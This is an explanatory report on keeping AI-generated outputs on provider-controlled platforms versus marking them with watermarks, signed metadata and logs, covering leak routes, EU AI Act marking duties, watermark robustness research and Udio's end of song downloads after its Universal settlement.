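# Keeping AI outputs on controlled platforms to contain harm

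## What confining outputs means and how it could fail

Output confinement means keeping what a generative AI system produces inside an environment the provider controls. People can use the output there but cannot freely take it away. A music generator confines its songs if subscribers can make and play them in the app but cannot download them. A company confines the websites its AI builds if it hosts them and gives customers no copy of the code. The music industry calls this arrangement a "walled garden".

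Confining outputs to a platform lets the provider control them after they are made. A provider that holds the only copy of an output can look up which account made it, inspect it, and take it down if it turns out to be a forged voice or a phishing page. The provider loses most of that control once someone else has saved the file. The main alternative is to let outputs leave the platform with some evidence of their origin attached. Confinement also makes outputs less useful to their makers, as with a song that cannot leave an app, so whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how much harm it prevents.

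### Access, confinement and marking

Discussions of AI safeguards often conflate three measures. Access control limits who may use a model and for what. Output confinement limits where the results may go. Marking lets the results circulate freely but attaches evidence of their origin. That evidence can be a visible label, a watermark (a signal built into the content), or provenance metadata. Provenance metadata, as in the C2PA industry standard, is a signed record of origin that travels with the file, and it is lost when somebody strips it out or re-records the content.

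Confining outputs limits where they can go, while access control limits who can use the system, and a developer can do either without the other. A laboratory that vets its customers and then lets them download everything controls access but doesn't confine outputs. An app can also let anonymous visitors generate pictures but display the pictures only on its own pages, which is confinement without access control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists limits on deployment, watermarks on outputs and metadata on outputs as separate safety measures. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fifteen already have a commercial basis. The twenty include access control, output filtering and certificates attached to individual outputs, but none governs where an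 output goes after the user receives it.

Access control is becoming more graded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use for educational systems, registration and recorded usage for research systems, and, for the most capable systems, access only for vetted organisations, with full identity checks, logging and provenance. Those checks and logs matter for confinement too, because a provider that keeps outputs on its own servers still lacks some of the control it wants if it does not know who made them.

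### What tracing, revocation and auditing require

To trace an output, a provider needs accounts and a generation log, which records each output, its time and the account behind it. If anyone can sign up with a throwaway email address, even a perfect match between a fake recording and the log may lead only to that address.

On a confined platform the lookup itself is easy: the offending output has an address on the provider's server, and the log entry belongs to that address. For a copy found elsewhere the provider has to search, and somebody may have cropped, compressed or reworded the copy in the meantime. Providers can prepare for this by storing a fingerprint of each output, a compact description against which they can match later copies. (Older writing on copy protection uses "fingerprint" for a mark that identifies the buyer of one particular copy. In the vocabulary used here, that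 is a watermark.)

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for text. The provider stores every output, compares a suspect text with all of them, and declares a match if the closest one is similar enough. Lowering the similarity threshold catches more heavily rewritten copies but also flags more human writing. With a log of 15 million outputs and a false alarm rate of 1%, the method recognised 97.3% of paraphrased passages generated in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those modelled on Wikipedia. Growing the log from 1 million entries to 15 million had lowered these rates by one percentage point for the books and almost ten for Wikipedia, so the method would probably do worse with a commercial log, which is far larger. Repeated paraphrasing is a bigger problem.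 *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five successive paraphrases can cut the accuracy of such matching by 75%. Storage is not an obstacle, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 would need about five terabytes a month.

A more practical limit is how long platforms keep their logs. According to vendor documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI's developer platform keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option to retain nothing. Google's equivalent keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. If a fake surfaces a year after somebody made it, neither log will still have a record of it. An app that stores each user's creations in a personal library in effect keeps a much longer log, at least until the user deletes items from it.

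Revocation means withdrawing an output, or the right to use it, after someone has made it. Whether the provider can technically withdraw the output itself depends on who serves the content. If every play of a song or visit to a page goes through the provider's servers, the provider can delete the item and the next request fails. If the user holds a file, the provider can withdraw only the legal permission, and then has to find the copies and persuade or sue whoever hosts them. The off-switches in Ansari's taxonomy differ from revocation because they suspend a running deployment, which stops new outputs but doesn't remove existing ones.

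Auditing needs a complete, unaltered log that some outsider has the right to read, and that access can conflict with privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a "recursive oversight problem", in which an overseer who can see everything could misuse that access, so somebody must oversee the overseer. Krishna and colleagues flag a related danger in their own scheme, since a public matching service would let anyone run queries against every response the model has ever given. The most intrusive form of audit is output checking, in which a reviewer looks at each result before it may leave a secure environment.

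### From structured access to confined outputs

The best-known argument for keeping AI behind an interface concerns access to models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave that name to letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of it. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface. OpenAI could monitor their activity, forbid uses such as spam, and block users who broke the rules.

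Shevlane's reasoning starts from the idea that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy a file of model parameters, and they can also run it on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. The rival approach is to publish some of the information and hold back the rest. Shevlane thinks this cannot work for technologies with both good and bad uses, because there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses only. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, and the rest had one that could not write replies.

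Shevlane adds two more problems with sharing information. Whoever shares it cannot later take it back, which is serious when nobody can forecast a technology's effects. Recipients can also easily pass it on, including to people the developer would never have approved.

Both points hold for outputs as much as for models, though Shevlane says little about outputs. He mainly discusses how a user could steal a model by collecting its answers and training a copycat on them, which he would counter with quotas on queries. But a downloaded song or a working piece of malicious code is also information in his sense. Trask and colleagues call the general problem the "copy problem". When somebody shares information, control over its use passes to the recipient, and no technical measure then restrains them, although law and social sanctions may. They think the problem "can never truly be solved", only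 made less harmful.

A provider can follow structured access fully and still lose control of everything its model makes. In one of Shevlane's examples, DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the COVID-19 virus's protein structures during the pandemic but kept the model in-house. DeepMind meant to release those outputs, and doing so was beneficial. If a provider did the same with a voice-cloning model, it would still control the model but not the cloned voices in circulation.

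Outputs are harder to confine than models. A user can get the full benefit of a model without ever seeing its parameters, but using most media means receiving a copy of the output, at least for a moment, in a form that a microphone or camera can record. For example, people can't hear a song without receiving the sound or read an answer without receiving the words. Hosted software is a partial exception, because visitors to a website see the pages but not the code on the server.

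Structured access also faces a political objection, that it concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Confining outputs strengthens the objection, because the provider then holds users' work as well as the model.

### The routes out

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a version of this problem. He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Ordinary access rules do not prevent such leaks, because the program needs the data to do its job. Lampson listed several ways the data could get out. The program might write to a file that its owner reads later, encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary its use of the machine in a pattern that another program could detect. He sorted these into storage,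 legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would guarantee confinement, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical". Without that rule, the defender has to list every channel and block each one, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the easier option of capping how much information the covert channels could carry.

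On an AI platform, the confined party is a person who can see and hear the outputs and probably has a phone, so total isolation is impossible. Lampson's advice still applies. The provider has to identify every way information could leave the platform, and where it cannot block one, it can try to limit how much gets through.

**Export** is the permitted route, through a download button or a programming interface. It is the easiest route to close, but also the one paying customers most want. Many platforms will compromise, for example by limiting downloads to expensive plans or by setting a monthly quota, which applies Lampson's cap to a legitimate channel.

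**Recapture** means recording what the screen or speaker presents. Biddle, England and colleagues noted in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that in the early 2000s, an analogue video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy and share programmes from cable or satellite television. Today a phone is enough to make the recording. An app can refuse to run while screen recording is on, but it can't stop someone from recording the output with a second device. The copy loses the provenance metadata and may lose some quality.

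Stolen and shared accounts can defeat confinement without any output leaving the platform. The provider restricts access by account and assumes that each account is one person, so a shared password widens the audience. The provider then logs all activity under the account owner's name, though the owner may be a victim of theft or one of several people using the same login. Biddle and colleagues listed trading passwords by email and newsgroup as an ordinary means of piracy. Ansari treats account identity and request tracing as a mature mechanism, used by all four vendors he surveyed, but rates it adequate against only two of the six kinds of adversary to which it applies.

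**Substitution** can defeat confinement even when nothing leaks, because users can switch to a generator that doesn't confine its outputs. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a single developer can make this possible for malicious users by releasing an equally capable model without restrictions. The most likely substitutes are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that these models spread quickly and irreversibly, beyond any central monitoring, and counts thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models lag only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

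Online piracy offers some evidence of how readily people switch. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that blocking one piracy site in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. Users went to other piracy sites or to VPN services, which can disguise a user's location. Blocking many sites at once did increase legal use, and the researchers attribute this to the added trouble of searching for an alternative and learning to use it. A provider that confines its outputs while its competitors do not is in the position of the single blocked site. But the study also suggests that enough inconvenience can deter people by itself.

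Users can get around a late ban by copying files before it takes effect and moving them to another platform. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, many of which had been used to make nonconsensual pornography. Users downloaded the models while they could, and 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that over 5,000 of them had reappeared on another platform. These were models, not outputs, but a provider that blocks exports after years of open downloads should expect users to respond in the same way.

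### When one copy is enough

The most pessimistic theory of confinement comes from a 2002 paper on piracy by Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft. By "darknet" they meant all the networks and habits through which people share digital content, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form that permits copying, that users will copy it if copying is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link those users to one another. A copy-protection system can therefore fail even if most people can't break it, because one skilled user can extract a clean copy and everyone else can get it from the darknet. Systems are weaker still when a trick that works on one device works on all of them, which Biddle and colleagues call "break once, break everywhere".

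*DarkNet* (2002), a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, observed that independent security experts had agreed on the argument for years, and that it drew attention because Microsoft employees were now making it. The post also objected to the word "darknet" because the same tools carry both baby pictures and stolen software. Six years later EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote that events kept proving the argument's assumptions true, and that online music had largely given up copy protection that year.

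This theory carries over to AI outputs less than it first seems to. Biddle and colleagues wrote about mass-market goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous customers, and they expressly left out military, industrial and personal secrets. Their second assumption also limits how far the theory applies. Unlike a new film, most generated songs and pictures interest nobody except the person who typed the prompt, so nobody will bother to copy them out. Finally, the theory depends on how well the sharing networks connect. Biddle and colleagues conceded that if people share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection is "highly effective". For the hard cases in between, where copies spread but slowly, they called for measurement.

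They also warned that a seller who tightens protection may drive customers to pirated copies, because a protected song is strictly less attractive than the same song without protection. An AI provider that tightens confinement may likewise lose users to a competitor.

### A simple model of exposure

A formula shows how the routes out weigh against each other. It comes from no source, and its numbers are invented purely for illustration.

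Exposure = (1 − s) · N · [V_in · (1 − q) + l · V_out] + s · N · V_open

N is the number of harmful outputs that people set out to make, and s is the share that they make elsewhere because of confinement. Each output made on the platform would draw V_in views there, but removal prevents a share q of those views. A share l of these outputs leaks, and each leaked output draws V_out views outside the platform. An output from a generator without confinement draws V_open views on average. V_out is much larger than V_open because people mostly copy out the outputs that others will want to see.

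This example uses N = 1,000, s = 0.1, V_in = 100, q = 0.5, l = 0.02, V_out = 10,000 and V_open = 500. Views inside the platform come to 45,000, leaked copies add 180,000, and outputs made elsewhere add 50,000. The total is 275,000 views, compared with 500,000 if nobody confined any outputs. Changing one number at a time gives the results below.

| Case | Total views |
|---|---|
| No confinement | 500,000 |
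| Confinement, with the numbers above | 275,000 |
| No removal inside the platform (q = 0) | 320,000 |
| No leaks at all (l = 0) | 95,000 |
| More leaks (l = 0.045) | 500,000 |
| Half of the harmful outputs made elsewhere (s = 0.5) | 375,000 |
| A platform with a large audience of its own (V_in = 1,000) | 680,000 |

In this model, substitution reduces the benefit of confinement but can't make confinement harmful, because an output made elsewhere does no more damage than it would have done without confinement. Leaks can eliminate the benefit, and at these values a leak rate of 4.5% is enough. A large audience on the platform can make confinement worse than no confinement, unless the provider removes harmful items quickly. The model uses views as a proxy for harm. It also treats the seven quantities as independent, which they are not, because stricter confinement would probably both lower the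 leak rate l and raise the substitution rate s.

Adding up views is reasonable for a defamatory song or a fake video clip. It is the wrong sum for an output that does its damage as soon as one capable person has it, such as a method for making a weapon or the details of a software flaw that nobody has fixed. For these the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one copy gets out. If N outputs would each suffice, and each leaks independently with probability l, that chance is

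1 − (1 − l)^N

With l = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance that at least one output escapes is about 63%, even though this leak rate is a twentieth of the one in the first example. To keep the chance below 5%, the provider would need a leak rate of roughly one in 20,000. Substitution matters more here than in the first formula, where it removes only part of the benefit. If just one of the thousand outputs comes from a generator that doesn't confine it, the chance is 100% whatever the value of l.

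## Marking outputs that are free to leave: watermarks, metadata and provider logs

The largest AI providers mostly let users take outputs off their platforms and rely on marking to show where they came from. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to give outputs a machine-readable mark and make them detectable as artificial. The marking technology must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

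### The European marking duty

The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that day. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin on an act amending the AI Act. The firm's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amending act's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the duty began. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

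In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) interpreted the duty broadly, to cover open-source systems and systems that people use only for fun. If someone makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card, the provider must still mark the picture. The person who made it does not have to add a visible label, and neither does a private individual who posts a deepfake on social media, because the Act's separate labelling duty binds only professional users. The machine-readable mark is therefore the only disclosure that the AI Act guarantees for amateur fakes.

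The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the duty into engineering requirements. Signing it is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The list does not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or the music generators Suno and Udio, but the legal duty still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

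The code requires signatories to mark most content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so for text a watermark is enough. Very short passages are exempt, with a cutoff of 200 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) Signatories must also offer a detector, free in most cases, and test whether their marks survive both ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. Ordinary processing includes filming a screen and re-recording audio from a speaker, so under the code marks should survive this where technically feasible.

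A provider that confines its outputs still has to mark them, and these rules make only small concessions. One layer of marking is enough for a generative system inside a physical product, in a closed environment "mainly instructive in nature", if technical measures stop outputs from being captured or exported. A music app on a phone would be unlikely to qualify, since anyone can record the phone's speaker. The code also lets a provider restrict its detector to the people who could see the content, if effective safeguards keep the content from the wider public.

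The European Commission's guidelines also exempt some industrial and business-to-business applications and fleeting content in real-time interactive sessions. The law firm Covington, writing about the May draft, called such exemptions narrow and gave closed industrial systems as an example.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. Often several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A watermark hides a pattern in many such choices.

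Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, describe a well-known design called the green-red scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. The provider chooses a secret key.
2. Before each new token, the software combines the key with the few tokens just written and with each candidate. From these it computes a number between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
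3. Candidates whose number falls below a threshold γ are "green" and the others are "red". With γ = 0.5, about half the vocabulary is green, and it is a different half whenever the preceding tokens change.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green candidate, and the model then draws a token as usual.
5. To test a text, a detector with the same key recomputes the colour of each token and counts the green ones.

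Text written without the key should be green at a rate of about γ. If g of n tokens are green, the detector calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce at least that many:

p = Pr[X ≥ g], where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability γ

The provider sets a threshold in advance, equal to the rate of false alarms it will accept, and the detector reports a watermark if p is below that threshold. In the version that Luan and colleagues use, a repeated combination of context and token counts only once, because its colour is always the same and repeats add no new evidence.

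The table below shows the test at work on invented numbers, with γ = 0.5.

| Text | Green tokens | Chance of at least this many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 15 | 2% |
| 200 tokens | 150 | less than one in a trillion |
| The same 200 tokens after someone replaces a quarter of them | about 121 | 0.2% |

Three quarters of the tokens are green in both the 20-token and the 200-token text, but only the longer text gives strong evidence. The last row assumes that a token's colour depends on the two tokens before it, so each replacement spoils up to three checks, one for the new token and one for each of the next two. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75³, or 42%, of the checks survive, and the rest come out green half the time. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would still flag the edited text, but one set to a rate of 1 in 100,000 would miss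 it.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The key and the preceding words replace the random number generator used to pick each word, without adding a bonus to any group of words. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which players use the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi could later tell from the moves that they had used it.

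Both methods depend on the model having more than one acceptable word to choose from. They can't hide a signal in a word that has only one correct option, such as the one that follows "Principia" in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Code also limits the choices, because a different token would often break it, and Anthropic says that code generally carries less watermarking than other text.

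### Marks in images, audio and files

For pictures, sound and video, a watermark can be a string of bits, encoded as changes to the pixels or the sound wave that are too small to notice. Software can add these changes after the model has finished, or the model can make them as it generates the content. A detector then reads the bits back. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested PixelSeal and VideoSeal, two open systems from Meta, with a 256-bit string. An unmarked picture matches about half of the bits by chance and matches 148 or more less than 1% of the time, so the statistical test resembles the one for text. A bit string can also carry a message, such as a number identifying the model or the user's account.

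To add signed metadata, the provider writes a short record of details such as which system made the file and when, then signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the provider's public certificate to check that the record is authentic and that nobody has altered it. The usual format is C2PA, which a coalition of technology and media companies developed. The European code names no format, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets its criteria for signed metadata.

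Forging such a record requires the private key, but anyone can remove one, often by accident. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all destroy it. OpenAI therefore uses both metadata and watermarks, because metadata holds more detail and watermarks are more likely to survive.

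OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024. It added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and its public checking tool accepts both images and audio files. It has also put visible watermarks on clips from its video app Sora. In October it began watermarking text to comply with the EU rules, and developers outside the EU can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

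Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the text watermark, though six older ones may not do so reliably if a developer changes certain sampling settings. Anthropic also attaches C2PA records to supported files. Its checker for those records is free, but its text detector is open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses with their own legal duties. Google has built SynthID into Gemini (InfoQ, 2026), and SynthID has marked more than ten billion items, according to Luan and colleagues.

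### How well the marks survive

OpenAI's text watermark is hard to detect once people edit the text. With a target of 1% false positives, its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are replaced (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The fall is steeper than in the worked example above, probably because OpenAI's watermark starts with a weaker signal.

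Research systems do better on unedited text. Luan and colleagues set their detector to allow one false alarm in 100,000. It recognised 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six out of a million texts without a watermark. But paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme they tested, and they conclude that watermark detection is suitable only for relatively intact text.

Nemecek and colleagues compared text, audio, video and images in a small experiment. They generated five outputs of each kind and made two edited versions of every output. The edits were paraphrasing and summarising for text, a change of speed and added noise for audio and video, and compression and added noise for images.

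| Medium | Watermark | Originals detected | Edited versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SynthID-Text | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | AudioSeal | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | PixelSeal | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | VideoSeal | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

Five outputs per medium are too few for reliable percentages. The experiment also had to use openly available models and watermarks, because commercial providers do not expose their detection scores. Still, the results for text and audio differed from those for images and video by too much to be luck. The difference matters for voice cloning and music, because a routine change of speed removed the watermark from all five audio recordings. The tests also used only ordinary edits, and an attacker trying to remove an image watermark would presumably do better than compression and noise.

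Nobody has yet defined how robust a mark must be to satisfy the law. The European code sets no numerical threshold and lets providers test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this rewards weak watermarks, because a company gets the reputational benefit of announcing a watermark whether or not it works well, and a strong one could drive users to competitors that leave their outputs unmarked.

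### False alarms, forgery and the public detector

When watermarked text is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 reader comments, each long enough to test, and 100 of them carry the watermark. A detector with OpenAI's figures would find 80 of those and wrongly flag about 99 of the others, so more than half of its alarms would be false. A detector that raised one false alarm per 100,000 texts would almost never flag an unmarked comment, but its stricter threshold would miss more of the watermarked ones.

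Even a correctly detected mark doesn't prove that an AI originally wrote the text. Claude's mark can also appear on a person's own text after Claude has translated or heavily edited it. The absence of a mark proves almost nothing. OpenAI's checking tool's results are inconclusive when it finds no mark, because someone may have stripped it.

People can also fake a watermark, which could damage a provider or discredit a genuine document. Luan and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, someone without the secret key can use exact feedback from a detector to assemble text that passes as watermarked. Their method worked against all three green-red detectors they tried. People can also use a detector to remove a watermark, by editing the text until the detector no longer finds it. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI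 Models* that anyone with an unrestricted detector could invade a person's privacy by scanning their public posts to learn which topics they use AI for.

This is hard to avoid under the EU's duty, which requires outputs to be detectable, so somebody has to answer queries. The code encourages limits on how often people may query a detector and allows providers to reserve text detection for verified experts. Huang and colleagues propose keys that work only on certain kinds of content. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for submissions in that chair's subject, and the key would reveal nothing about other papers. This limits the damage from a leaked key but doesn't stop a chair from misusing the key within that subject.

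### Limits in principle

Some of these weaknesses would remain even with better engineering. A text watermark consists of choices among acceptable words, so someone who rewords the whole text can remove the watermark and keep the meaning. Anthropic accepts this about Claude's watermark and responds that a completely rewritten text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a reasonable answer for a student's essay but a poor one for disinformation, which does harm mostly through its claims.

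A stronger reply is that many people won't make the effort to rewrite the text. If they have Claude rewrite it, the new version carries a fresh Claude watermark, since Claude chose the new words. But they can use an open-weight model instead. Although the AI Act covers open-source systems too, a person who runs a model on their own computer can usually skip the watermarking step. Confinement has the same problem, because people can switch to a model outside the controlled platform.

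Cryptographers have responded with weaker guarantees. Huang and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that their watermark survives if edits change no more than a fixed fraction of the output. A thorough paraphrase exceeds any such limit. Luan and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of an edit that preserves meaning, so they measure robustness by experiment.

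A larger bonus for green tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text by pushing the model towards worse words. "Undetectable" watermarks largely avoid this problem, because nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish marked outputs from ordinary ones, so readers should notice no loss of quality. However, they need outputs with plenty of randomness, so they do not help with short or factual passages. Longer text can compensate for a weak signal, but the amount needed for a given level of confidence grows with the inverse square of the surplus of green tokens over chance. If chance would give 50% green tokens and the actual share falls from 75% to 60%, the detector needs about six times as much text.

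### Matching copies against a log

A provider can also compare a suspect copy with its stored outputs, as Krishna and colleagues did in their 2023 experiment. Their method detected paraphrased text far better than the text watermarks above, and it does not alter the output.

Under the European code, logging and fingerprinting are optional, and a provider cannot meet its duty with them alone. The code's privacy conditions would also make such a log less useful for tracing. The log may contain only output data, users must be able to control what goes into it and how long it stays, and the provider must delete stored outputs once they have served their purpose. A log of outputs alone can show that a provider's system made a clip but not who asked for it. If users can limit what goes into the log, those who intend harm will presumably do so. A provider could still trace a clip through a separate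 log that links outputs to accounts, like those OpenAI and Google keep for weeks or months to monitor abuse.

Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research, argue that logging cannot replace watermarks because it requires substantial storage and coordination between companies, could expose private conversations, and does not work for open-source models. Storage is manageable for text, but coordination is harder, because someone who finds a suspicious recording does not know which provider's log to search. Watermarks have the same problem, since each provider's detector recognises only that provider's marks. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

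### Marking and confinement compared

A mark alone usually identifies the provider but not the person who made the output. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, and the code encourages metadata that names the company and the system but leaves out private information. To find the account behind a marked output, the provider needs a log that links outputs to accounts. An open platform can get much of a confined platform's tracing ability by storing what its users make, but this reduces their privacy.

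Marking does not change the number of escaped copies in the exposure formula above. It can only lower V_out, the number of views each copy draws. That reduction depends on other companies, because the sites that carry the copies have to look for marks and then label or remove what they find. The code merely encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata.

Marking makes it easier than confinement does for outsiders to check a provider's work. A journalist can run OpenAI's checking tool on an image from anywhere on the web, but would need the provider's permission to search a confined platform's log. With Luan and colleagues' system, an organisation can also test a confidential document without showing it to the provider, and get a result that a third party can later verify. The provider can refuse to answer, but it cannot pass off a false answer as true.

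Marks offer the least protection when a single copy is enough to cause harm, as with working attack code. A label can warn viewers that a video is fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a program or following a recipe. Code can also carry only a weak watermark.

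## Udio: a music generator that stopped all downloads

Udio let people download the songs they made with it for about eighteen months, then abruptly stopped all downloads. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company and launched it in April 2024. Udio could turn a written prompt into a finished song in under 40 seconds and was soon making about ten songs a second, or 864,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*.

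In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Udio and its rival Suno for copyright infringement. Both defendants argued that training a model on copyrighted music was "fair use", an exception in American copyright law. Udio got out of this dispute over training data by restricting its model's outputs.

Downloads were part of what Udio's customers paid for. Before the settlement, according to the music distributor RouteNote, free users of Udio's iPhone app could export songs as audio or video. For $10 a month, subscribers also got high-quality WAV files and stems, which are separate recordings of parts of a song, such as the vocals or drums.

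### The settlement and the 48-hour window

Universal and Udio announced their settlement on 29 October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) said the deal included a compensation payment, licences for recordings and compositions, and a new subscription service planned for 2026. Until then, the existing product would stay available, with users' creations kept inside a "walled garden". Tim Ingham noted in *On… Universal’s pincer move, and Suno’s legal loneliness* that the detailed terms are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Universal demanded an end to downloads or Udio offered it.

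In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, told users that downloads would end that day. He called this "a significant sacrifice". As compensation, he offered subscribers 1,200 extra credits, plus another 1,000 that would never expire, which they could use to make more songs but not to download them.

Subscribers protested on Reddit, X and Discord. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quoted one user who had asked for an immediate refund and another who was angry at losing access to their own songs. A Reddit user complained that the change completely altered how subscribers used a platform they had helped to build. Sanchez held an online meeting with subscribers, but participants said it changed nothing, according to heise's *AI Music*.

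Udio then partly reversed its decision by reopening downloads for 48 hours from 11 am Eastern time on Monday 3 November, as VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025) reported. Udio's original terms applied to songs saved in that time, so users owned them and could use them commercially. The AI Musicpreneur, a site for musicians who use AI, attributed the reversal to subscribers' threats of legal action.

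Warner settled its own lawsuit and licensed its music to Udio on 19 November. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, followed in January 2026, and the publisher Kobalt and the distributor Believe did so in April. Sony is still suing Udio. In July 2026 it filed a second case, alleging that Udio had copied 30,117 Sony recordings (William Boles, 2026, *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping*).

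### What keeps the songs inside

Udio users can currently make, play and share songs within the service. They can't put them on streaming services or use them in their own videos, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). In its announcement, Universal also promised "fingerprinting" and "filtering" without explaining either. Filtering probably means blocking prompts or uploads that draw on protected music. Udio already had a form of fingerprinting before the settlement. It had brought in Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, to help streaming services recognise Udio's songs, as Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s mobile app launches on iOS* reported.

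In July 2026 Udio added digital rights management (DRM), the kind of copy protection that film streaming services use. DRM encrypts the stream and gives the key only to approved player software. Udio now supports three DRM systems, from Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

The planned replacement, a phone app called Starstruck, ties every song to an artist who has agreed to take part. Cherie Hu described the app in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, based on a recording of a private webinar that Udio and Kobalt held on 30 April 2026. Fans will be able to make one artist "cover" another's song, keep the lyrics but replace the music, change a recording's genre, or, within limits on topic and language, write lyrics for a chosen artist's voice. Artists and songwriters opt in through their labels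 and publishers and earn royalties each time a fan presses "create".

Fans will pay for one of two subscriptions, each with a monthly limit on creations. Whoever holds the participating artist's rights, usually a label, will own the recordings, and nobody will be able to export them. To prevent exports, Udio plans to encrypt the streams, put an inaudible watermark in every song, and give distributors and streaming services fingerprints so they can block copies that people try to upload.

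Starstruck does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, although Udio and Universal had promised a new service that year. In August, rgb.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off* found downloads still disabled, Udio's old models still in use and no launch date. In September, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) described Universal's platform with Udio as still in development. Users have therefore spent more than a year under the restrictions without the licensed features meant to make up for them.

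### Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs

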